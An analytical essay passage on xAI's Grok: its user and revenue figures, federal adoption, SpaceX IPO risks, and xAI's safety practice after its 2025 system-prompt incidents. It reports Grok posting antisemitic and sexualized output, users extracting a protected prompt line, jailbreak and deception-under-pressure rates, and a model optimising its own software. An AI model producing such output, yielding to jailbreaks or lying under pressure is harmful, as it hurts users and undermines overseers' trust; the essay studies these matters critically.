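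Grok's later decline fits this explanation. After xAI restricted image generation to subscribers in March, average daily users of the mobile app fell from 13.9 million that month to 12.2 million in April, according to Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). Grok dropped from second among chatbot apps in January, behind ChatGPT, to fifth by April. Users may have left because of the new charge for images, or because rivals were better, since Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had all overtaken it. Disgust at the scandal is a less likely cause, because the fall began months after the worst headlines.

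Grok recovered slightly in August 2026, and the growth again followed a new model, Grok 4.6, which xAI released that month. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that US downloads rose 16.6% in August, the first increase since January, and daily users rose 1.9%.

Claude grew far more without an Unhinged mode. Its share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then fell to 14.4% in August. Controversy may have helped Claude too, because the Trump administration blacklisted Anthropic during that rise. Even so, a small chatbot can evidently gain millions of new users without marketing itself as rude.

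Grok's US users have become less likely to abandon it. In the second quarter of 2025, 45% of them stopped using the app. By the first quarter of 2026 the figure was 36%, which Apptopia still considers high. Apptopia also found that 82% of Grok's weekly US users in February 2026 were male, compared with 50% for ChatGPT and 45% for Gemini. This imbalance had been shrinking, so the image scandal didn't create it, but generating millions of unwanted pictures of women was unlikely to reduce it.

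### Advertisers and business customers

Users may enjoy an outrageous reply from Grok, but a company whose advertisement appears beside it only risks having customers associate the two. The advertisers still on X in 2025 had already tolerated two years of controversy, though, so they were probably harder to scare away than the ones who had left.

The available financial figures are too broad to show whether advertisers punished X for Grok's controversies. SpaceX's AI unit, which contains both X and xAI, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) calculates that Twitter alone once took in about 50% more in a quarter. But the $818 million includes subscriptions as well as advertising, and it doesn't show whether any advertiser left because of Grok. X's daily US use during that quarter, when the image scandal was under way, was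 28% higher than a year earlier, although the share of users who quit each quarter had been rising since early 2024.

Money from users has given the company some protection. In December 2025 the X and Grok apps together earned $46 million before store fees, 84% more than X's app a year earlier, according to Appfigures' *X's Revenue Doubled When It Split Grok Into Its Own App*. Subscribers who choose the product for its manner can partly replace the revenue lost from advertisers who dislike it. At that rate, though, the apps would bring in about $550 million a year, less than a third of the $1.8 billion that X made from advertising in 2025.

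A provocative brand is harder to sell to businesses. An employer that buys a chatbot for its staff gains little or nothing from the supplier's notoriety and has to explain itself if the chatbot insults a client. In the formula, g is close to zero for these buyers.

Very few corporate employees use Grok. Netskope, a security company that tracks which online services its corporate customers connect to, found that 2 in every 1,000 people at those companies used it, down from a peak of 5. Those who did spent less than half as much time on it as ChatGPT users spent on ChatGPT. Reuters reported these figures in *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026), where Netskope's Ray Canzanese predicts that Grok "is just not going to enter the mainstream for corporate America".

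Even at its peak, Grok had hardly any business customers, so most of the shortage can't be the result of existing customers leaving over scandal. Scandal may have kept new ones from signing up, but so may habit or a preference for other models. Whatever the cause, the shortage matters a great deal to SpaceX, which told investors that it expects to earn far more from AI for businesses and other large organizations than from anything else it does. It values that market at $26.5 trillion. Provocation has helped make Grok famous among consumers, but these organizations have little use for provocation.

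### Official favour and federal use

The US government briefly punished Grok, then rewarded it. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other federal agencies, called off a deal with xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, but announced a new one on 25 September. Any agency could use Grok 4 until March 2027 for a total of 42 cents, with help from xAI's engineers (GSA, 2025). Musk thanked President Trump and said that xAI's AI was "now unlocked for every federal agency".

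Within a week of the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In early 2026, while several foreign governments were investigating Grok's images, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the military's hub for using AI on unclassified work. In May, xAI became one of seven companies cleared to run their models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

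Federal policy had also moved closer to the way xAI marketed itself. On 23 July 2025, two weeks after the posts, Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma.

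This made part of Musk's complaint about his rivals a condition of selling to the federal government. A developer that trained a chatbot to be more inclusive now risked losing federal business, as developers of offensive chatbots traditionally had. But the order's wording doesn't exempt conservative bias, and the prompt edits of July 2025, which moved many of Grok's answers to the right, look like the kind of deliberate judgment it forbids. xAI could reply that it publishes its prompts, since the order accepts disclosure of a system prompt as one way to be transparent about such judgments. The order also gives Grok no preference over rivals that meet the same standard, and Grok, Gemini and Claude scored about the same on Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

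Civilian agencies then hardly used Grok. Reuters examined their 2025 AI inventories and found more than 400 uses with a named supplier. Three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models (including Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on them), 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission ran limited tests of Grok. Staff at the Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services used it for small jobs such as first drafts and social media posts.

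The count probably understates Grok's use. Many agencies left the supplier's name blank, definitions of a "use" varied, and the inventories leave out the Pentagon and most national security work. Grok was also at a disadvantage because GSA's agreement took effect in late September and so covered only about three months of the year. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution nevertheless called the inventories the most comprehensive record of AI use outside the military and intelligence agencies, and a few blank entries could not explain a gap of 234 to 3.

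Later reporting suggests Grok did not catch up quickly. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP High, the security approval for sensitive civilian work, but three of its technology staff told Reuters in May 2026 that they didn't know of anyone there using Grok. The month before, xAI had lost a bid to build a product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the bid said the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements.

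Pressure from above hadn't made up for this either. In 2025 Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team he led at the start of Trump's second term, told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use Grok although the department hadn't approved it. Political support can get a chatbot onto the list of approved products and can evidently shorten a punishment, but it can't make civil servants prefer that chatbot to an equally cheap one.

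### Scandal, quality or price?

Price explains very little of Grok's failure in Washington, because its competitors also offer their models to agencies for almost nothing, hoping to sell them expensive contracts later. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists general obstacles to adoption, including a shortage of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, difficulties with purchasing and funding, and low public trust. These would slow every supplier, so they can't explain Grok's tiny share of the total.

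The evidence for quality as the explanation is stronger. A Pentagon source told Reuters that staff at DARPA, the department's research agency, used Gemini for engineering analysis and Claude for coding, writing and research, partly because Grok is "just not the best model out there". This is one person's account of one agency, but it is consistent with the lost bid and with the app figures, in which Grok gained users after xAI released better models and lost them as rivals improved.

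Vineet Jain, who runs the business software company Egnyte, gave Reuters a different explanation. He said the low use suggests Grok lacks the security the government requires. The pending FedRAMP application is consistent with this. The Pentagon's decision to allow Grok on classified networks is some evidence against it, though civilian agencies apply their own rules.

Scandal may still have hurt xAI indirectly, by delaying Grok's entry into GSA's programme. GSA said Grok was the last of the leading models to join. If the cancelled deal had gone ahead in the summer of 2025, some agencies might have tried Grok before they got used to another product. An office that has built its routines around Copilot has little reason to switch. xAI could therefore lose customers for years because of a dispute that officials settled in eleven weeks, even if none of those customers objected to what Grok wrote.

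The same difficulty applies to consumers, because xAI tends to release new products around the time of its scandals. The method that Gillingham and colleagues used for Tesla would help separate the effects of the scandals from those of the products. Someone with download figures for each county could check whether Grok's use fell in Democratic counties relative to Republican ones after July 2025 or January 2026, and whether other chatbots showed the same change. A partisan reaction should change use in one group of counties relative to the other, whereas a better model should appeal to both. For the image scandal, comparing men's and women's use would be more informative than comparing voters, since women were the main targets.

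### Investors and the litigation reserve

Grok's record did not keep investors away from SpaceX. Its shares began trading on 12 June 2026, in a sale that raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). SpaceX's merger with xAI four months earlier, just after the worst weeks of the image scandal, had valued xAI at $250 billion. But Musk controlled both companies, so that price is poor evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

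The share sale also doesn't show what investors thought of Grok, because they could buy it only together with rockets and the Starlink satellite network. Even the AI business earns much of its money from renting out its computers rather than from Grok. Anthropic, which Musk had accused of hating Western civilization, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for them until May 2029. That is $15 billion a year, more than four times what X and xAI together would earn at their first-quarter 2026 rate. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that the deal makes the computing equipment valuable whether or not Grok succeeds.

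The shareholder group that complained most publicly about xAI was worried about its staff. SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owns no SpaceX shares, wrote to the US Securities and Exchange Commission four days after they began trading. It objected that the prospectus hadn't mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders had left, or that Musk had said in March that xAI "is being rebuilt from the foundations up". The group wanted to know whether SpaceX had considered reducing the stated value of xAI's assets.

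SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the prospectus filed on 1 June, warns investors that Spicy and Unhinged modes could lead to bad publicity, lawsuits, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where and through whom the company can sell its products. It adds that regulators could make SpaceX restrict or withdraw such modes, and that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores. It attributes periods of falling Grok downloads to competitors' releases, product updates and shifts in users' habits, not to scandal.

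Some of these risks had already happened. Satter, Wang and Dastin (2026) reported in April that a draft warned of losing access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past". The prospectus is more neutral about Musk's fame, stating that the attention he draws could affect business, regulators and the share price for better or worse. This implies that both l and g are real.

Zeff and Dave (2026), in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, report that as of December 2025 SpaceX had reserved $530 million for possible litigation losses. Companies make such a reserve when they consider a loss probable and can estimate it, so the figure is a better guide than SpaceX's warnings about what might go wrong. But only part of the reserve relates to complaints that Grok made sexualized images, and Zeff and Dave don't say how large a part. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and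 Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, gives the impression that all of it does.

Even a small part of the reserve would be large compared with what Grok's provocations have earned. If a tenth of it, an arbitrary fraction, were for Grok's images, that would be $53 million, or almost eight months of the app's net revenue at its August 2025 level. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the burden, because xAI also sells Grok outside the app. But the reserve predates the suits that Baltimore and three states filed in 2026, and any damages in those cases may be additional.

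When xAI was independent, legal costs of this size might have offset the benefit of many new users. For SpaceX, the whole reserve is less than half of what Anthropic pays it in a month. The merger gave Grok's owner more to lose, but it also made each loss easier to afford. In March 2026, when the first class action over the images had been filed or was about to be, PC Gamer quoted Musk's standard for Grok's pictures and videos, "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," which doesn't account for the consent that actors in R-rated films give to appear in them.

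## Safety work when embarrassment is not a restraint

Grok's scandals involved hateful posts and sexualized pictures. AI developers also try to prevent rarer harms that could be far larger, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems. It is debatable whether a company that tolerates embarrassing output is likely to neglect these dangers too.

One position is that a company could stop trying to keep its chatbot from telling racist jokes and still keep it from explaining how to culture a virus, because the two jobs take different tests and often different people. The company might even think more clearly, since embarrassment is a poor guide to danger. A slur makes headlines, while accurate advice about a pathogen, given privately to the wrong person, may go unnoticed until somebody uses it. A model that seldom refuses could also help safety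 researchers who use one AI to check another's work and need it to read ugly material without refusing.

The opposing position is that both jobs depend on the same routines. Somebody has to review changes, test them before release and monitor the results, and staff who see a problem must be able to object. Outsiders can't see how these routines are applied to biological weapons risks, but they can see a public failure and ask which routine should have caught it. On this view, a public failure is also a reason to doubt the safety work that outsiders can't see.

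xAI gave outsiders an unusually good chance to test this. After the "white genocide" replies of May 2025 it promised to publish its system prompts, review changes more strictly and monitor Grok around the clock. The antisemitic posts came less than eight weeks later.

### The May promises in July

xAI did publish prompts, and publication worked to some extent. Outsiders could read the "politically incorrect" instruction while it was in force, and Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that people noticed on GitHub when xAI deleted it. A week later xAI posted its repairs to Grok 4 there too. Willison (2025), in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, could match each repair to the fault it addressed.

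But the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour on 8 July came from an update to other software, which added them to @grok's prompt. The company's full statement, which a personal website reproduces under the title *Groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions, three of which xAI blamed. At least one of the other eight, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", had been in the prompt xAI published in May. Willison found that the line about offending the politically correct was missing from the public history. Either xAI had retired that line before it began publishing, or it had used the line without publishing it. Willison thought that updating the public copy by hand was inadequate and wanted xAI to automate it.

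The promise of stricter review is harder to check. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* calls the added checks "unspecified", and xAI never described them. In their first known test, an engineer accepted an outsider's "white genocide" edit, which xAI then had to reverse. In July, xAI didn't suggest that anyone had acted without permission. The promised checks were meant to stop an employee from bypassing review, and they would do little about an approved change with unforeseen effects. xAI may therefore have kept this promise without making Grok much safer.

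Testing should have caught such a change. xAI said in the July statement that it evaluates each new model by itself, then connects it to @grok and tests the combination, including the system prompt, against "the distribution of personas on X". The update of 7 July changed neither the model nor the published prompt, and xAI didn't explain whether it skipped the tests for this update or ran them and missed the problem. Afterwards its engineers replayed the threads that had produced the worst replies. They could have done something similar beforehand with older threads, since X had plenty of hostile ones.

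The monitoring team had the clearest failure. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI noticed bad replies "on the morning of July 8", and it disabled @grok at 3:13 that afternoon. Even if staff noticed just before noon, they took more than three hours to turn the account off, after missing the problem for almost thirteen. If they noticed earlier, the response was slower still, taking up to about fifteen hours. The team was supposed to work around the clock, and some antisemitic replies had already appeared over the preceding weekend.

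The July statement includes some evidence for the first position. xAI said the failure affected no other service running on its models. It also published far more detail than it had in May, and promised more monitoring and new steps before each release. In August 2026, however, users again got @grok to post offensive messages, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).

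Mowshowitz had already treated the February, May and July incidents of 2025 as a pattern, writing that three escalating times "is enemy action". If that means xAI intended the incidents, it goes too far, because nobody has shown that xAI wanted the July posts. But all three incidents involved Grok's system prompt, and xAI also relies on system prompts to prevent much worse things than rude posts.

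### Criticism from OpenAI and Anthropic

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card, also called a model card, the report in which a developer explains what it tested and what it found. Researchers at rival companies objected. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes his complaint that there was no information about tests for dangerous capabilities, and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods. He could not tell "if any safety training was done". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the failure to publish a report "reckless".

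Both men worked for competitors, and Barak wrote that he hadn't wanted to post about Grok for that reason. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had also been criticized for late safety reports. Google took months to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model. xAI responded that it had tested Grok 4 internally.

Barak's complaint bears on the first position. A company that had dropped only brand safety would still have trained its model to refuse to give advice on chemical weapons, since that has nothing to do with manners or political caution. If he described Grok 4 correctly, xAI was neglecting both brand safety and the prevention of serious harm that summer. He also objected to the companions, which he thought took the industry's worst problems with emotional dependence and tried "to amplify them".

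xAI was late by its own schedule as well. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 February, covered only future models not yet in development and promised an updated version within three months. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed after six, on 20 August. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date, six weeks after the model's release. The rivals' criticism may have hastened both documents, though xAI had already promised one of them. If it did, xAI minds embarrassment in front of other AI researchers, whom it needs to recruit, more than it minds offending the public.

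xAI's August framework used a model's score on MASK to define an acceptable risk that the model would deceive people. MASK tests whether a model will state what it believes when pressured to lie, and xAI would deploy a model that was dishonest in fewer than half of the cases. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic misbehaviour the framework was supposed to prevent. The threshold of one half is also very lenient for a company whose main selling point is honesty.

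### What xAI counts as safety

The framework's 2025 versions cover two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. xAI wrote the version dated 31 December 2025 to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The latest version took effect on 30 June 2026 and names four risk domains:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- help with cyberattacks;
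- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the misuse of a very persuasive model on a large scale.

xAI took these domains from a European code of practice for AI developers. Hate speech and sexualized pictures are not among them, though xAI says it may identify other risks. On paper, this is close to what the first position recommends, since xAI reserves the word "safety" mostly for severe harm.

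Some of the commitments are firmer than others. xAI must evaluate a model before releasing it to the public, and it will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year. But it says only that it "may" shut the system down in response to an incident or investigate the cause afterwards. In 2025 xAI gave a number that critics could see was lenient, whereas this framework refers repeatedly to thresholds but gives no numbers. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model is below the framework's thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing what the thresholds are.

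The framework also gives a reason to think Grok's public failures are relevant to severe risks. It lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious use: xAI trains its models to refuse, runs filters on questions about weapons, and uses the system prompt to enforce its "basic refusal policy". If an update can add retired instructions to @grok's prompt without anyone noticing, a similar update might remove or contradict an instruction about nerve agents. xAI would then be relying on the training and filters alone, though these might still prevent a disaster.

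The framework would not clearly require a new test in that situation either. It lists four events after which xAI may run smaller evaluations, including the release of an updated model, a serious incident, and a use or integration that materially increases risk. The July 2025 update involved no new model, and nobody recognized the added risk until the posts appeared.

The model reports have improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reused a refusal test made up of single requests, which can't reproduce the way hostile threads drew @grok into antisemitism one reply at a time. The August card for Grok 4.6 adds long conversations, in which attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time. It appeared before xAI put the model into its consumer chatbot. Its other safety results are mixed:

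| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complied with harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Gave in to standard jailbreaks, meaning tricks to get around safeguards | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Gave in on StrongREJECT, a public test of such tricks | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failed a user in a self-harm crisis | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lied under pressure, on a corrected version of MASK | 0.67% | 1.90% |

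xAI's best evidence concerns hacking. On its HackerBench test, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of harmful or dual-use requests, compared with 22.8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 35.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it refused none of the harmless ones. The chatbot that Musk sells as the one that refuses less was therefore the strictest of the models tested. If this result is representative, a provocative developer can guard against serious misuse as well as a cautious one. But xAI wrote the test, and a developer that knows its own test well can hardly avoid building safeguards that suit it. When xAI launched Grok 4.7 in September, it advertised a record on the same test and another on LatchBio, which concerns malicious biology research, according to Deutscher.

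The Grok 4.6 card includes no separate result for hate speech or political bias, and it omits the "Epistemic Bias" test listed in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*. It does report 0.00% compliance with requests for child sexual abuse material. This is reassuring, but Grok 4.6 produces only text, so the result doesn't cover the image tools behind the January 2026 scandal.

### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades companies' safety practices twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators. xAI scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision.

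The Future of Life Institute's published grades suggest that neglect of brand safety and neglect of severe risks don't always go together. If they did, companies would rank in roughly the same order for both, and the grades don't quite fit that pattern.

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
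| Z.ai | C− | F | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | D− | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

xAI did worse than the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms but slightly better on risk assessment and frameworks, which fits the view that the two jobs are separate. The differences are small, though, and xAI's better grades are still a D− and a D. "Current harms" is also a broad category that includes privacy, watermarks and military use, so it measures much more than embarrassing output. The table also shows that a company can fail without selling provocation, since neither DeepSeek nor Mistral markets its models that way and both scored below xAI.

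xAI's low score may partly reflect its failure to answer the institute's survey. It was one of four companies that didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which also notes that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't account for the new framework or the Grok 4.6 card.

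One of the reviewers' criticisms still applied in August. They had complained that xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities had no data on AI research and development, a concern because a model that improves AI systems could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. The Grok 4.6 card has a section on this ability but presents it as a selling point. An early version of the model spent five hours trying 297 ways to speed up its own chat software, then proposed seven changes, three of which now run in the live product. The card applies safety thresholds to biological knowledge but not to these results.

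Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) is closer to what ordinary users encounter. The nonprofit, which reviews technology for families, tested the app, the website and @grok, and in January rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". It criticized Grok's age checks and content moderation when Apple's store listed the app as suitable for users aged thirteen and over.

The institute says it publishes the index partly to create "reputational pressure". Five companies answered its survey, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios this showed that "they care". An index that works by shaming companies will have the least effect on a developer that tolerates embarrassment, and that developer may also most need outside pressure.

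### Staff who object

Employees can stop a bad release before outsiders know about it, but there is little public evidence about whether xAI's staff could do so. New Mexico's allegation that xAI ignored warnings from its own staff is unproven. An anonymous former employee reportedly said that Musk wanted the model "more unhinged", but that describes an attitude, and a dated memo that managers ignored would be stronger evidence.

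Most of xAI's co-founders left in the two months after the image scandal, but Bloomberg Government's report does not connect their departures with safety. People also leave after a merger because their shares have become valuable or because they dislike the new arrangement. Whatever their reasons, xAI lost the researchers with the most standing to contradict Musk.

xAI's *Trust & Safety* page says that the company "actively" hires safety researchers and takes every report of a problem seriously. The institute's survey included sixteen questions about protection for whistleblowers, which would have been an easy way to support that claim.

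### Failures of more cautious developers

Fear of embarrassment has not kept xAI's rivals out of serious trouble. The Future of Life Institute's account of early 2026 describes a growing number of wrongful-death suits against companies including OpenAI and Google, over claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. The institute's reviewers also criticized Anthropic for military work, citing a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 children. Anthropic had earlier lost a Pentagon contract by refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. Asked about the strike, chief executive Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use didn't violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

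Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Breaking such a pledge could matter far more than an obscene reply, but a screenshot of it would probably attract less attention.

In each of these cases, the public could not see the problem while it was developing. A conversation with a suicidal user is private until a family sues, military use is largely secret, and a company can weaken a pledge by changing a few sentences in a long document. A company focused on brand safety learns to prevent what people will notice and share. OpenAI and Anthropic protect their brands and, as the grades indicate, also test better and disclose more than xAI, but that doesn't show that fear of embarrassment is the reason. Both employ many people who worry about severe risks for reasons other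 than embarrassment, and Mistral, which also has a brand to protect, came last.

Mistral disputes its grade. It told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add whatever controls they need.

### Should developers have to publish their system prompts?

Of the promises xAI made in May, publishing system prompts would be the most obviously useful rule for all developers. It takes little effort because the text already exists, and it matters because, as Mahadevan, the Poynter specialist, told PolitiFact, "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Published prompts also let outsiders run experiments. The Decoder explains that The New York Times could trace Grok's move to the right only because it had the prompts from different dates.

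Voluntary publication of prompts puts the more open company at a disadvantage. Reporters could criticize the "politically incorrect" line because xAI had published it, while an equally slanted instruction at a secretive rival would have gone unnoticed. In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the prompts of its chat products, with an archive going back to July 2024. He either overlooked xAI's GitHub page or didn't think it counted. A legal requirement to publish prompts would expose every developer to the same scrutiny.

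Developers can object that prompts contain trade secrets and show attackers which rules to get around. This objection has some merit for instructions about weapons, which a law could let companies disclose only to a regulator. It has less merit for instructions about politics or the owner's reputation. Users got Grok to recite the February 2025 line protecting Musk despite an instruction in the prompt not to, so secrecy gave xAI little protection.

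The bigger difficulty is making the published version complete. On 8 July 2025 the public file could have been accurate and still omitted the instructions that caused the harm, because other software added them later. A useful law would have to cover all the standing text a developer sends to the model, wherever it comes from, and require software to publish each change with the time it took effect. Outsiders would also need a way to check that the published text was the one in use. They could run it on the same model and compare the answers with the live product's, much as Kröger and Barkett compared two versions of Grok 4's prompt. That would be difficult for @grok, whose answers also depend on the thread and on search results.

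Even a complete prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training. The Decoder noted after the July apology that xAI still disclosed little about Grok's training data or how it shapes the model's behaviour. A developer that had to publish an awkward instruction could instead train the model on examples that produce the same answers, and no one reading the prompt would know. Training would take longer and cost more than editing the prompt, so a publication rule would at least make it harder to change a chatbot's politics overnight.

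Publication also helps only if someone acts on what it reveals. The "politically incorrect" line was public before Grok praised Hitler, and xAI removed it only afterwards.
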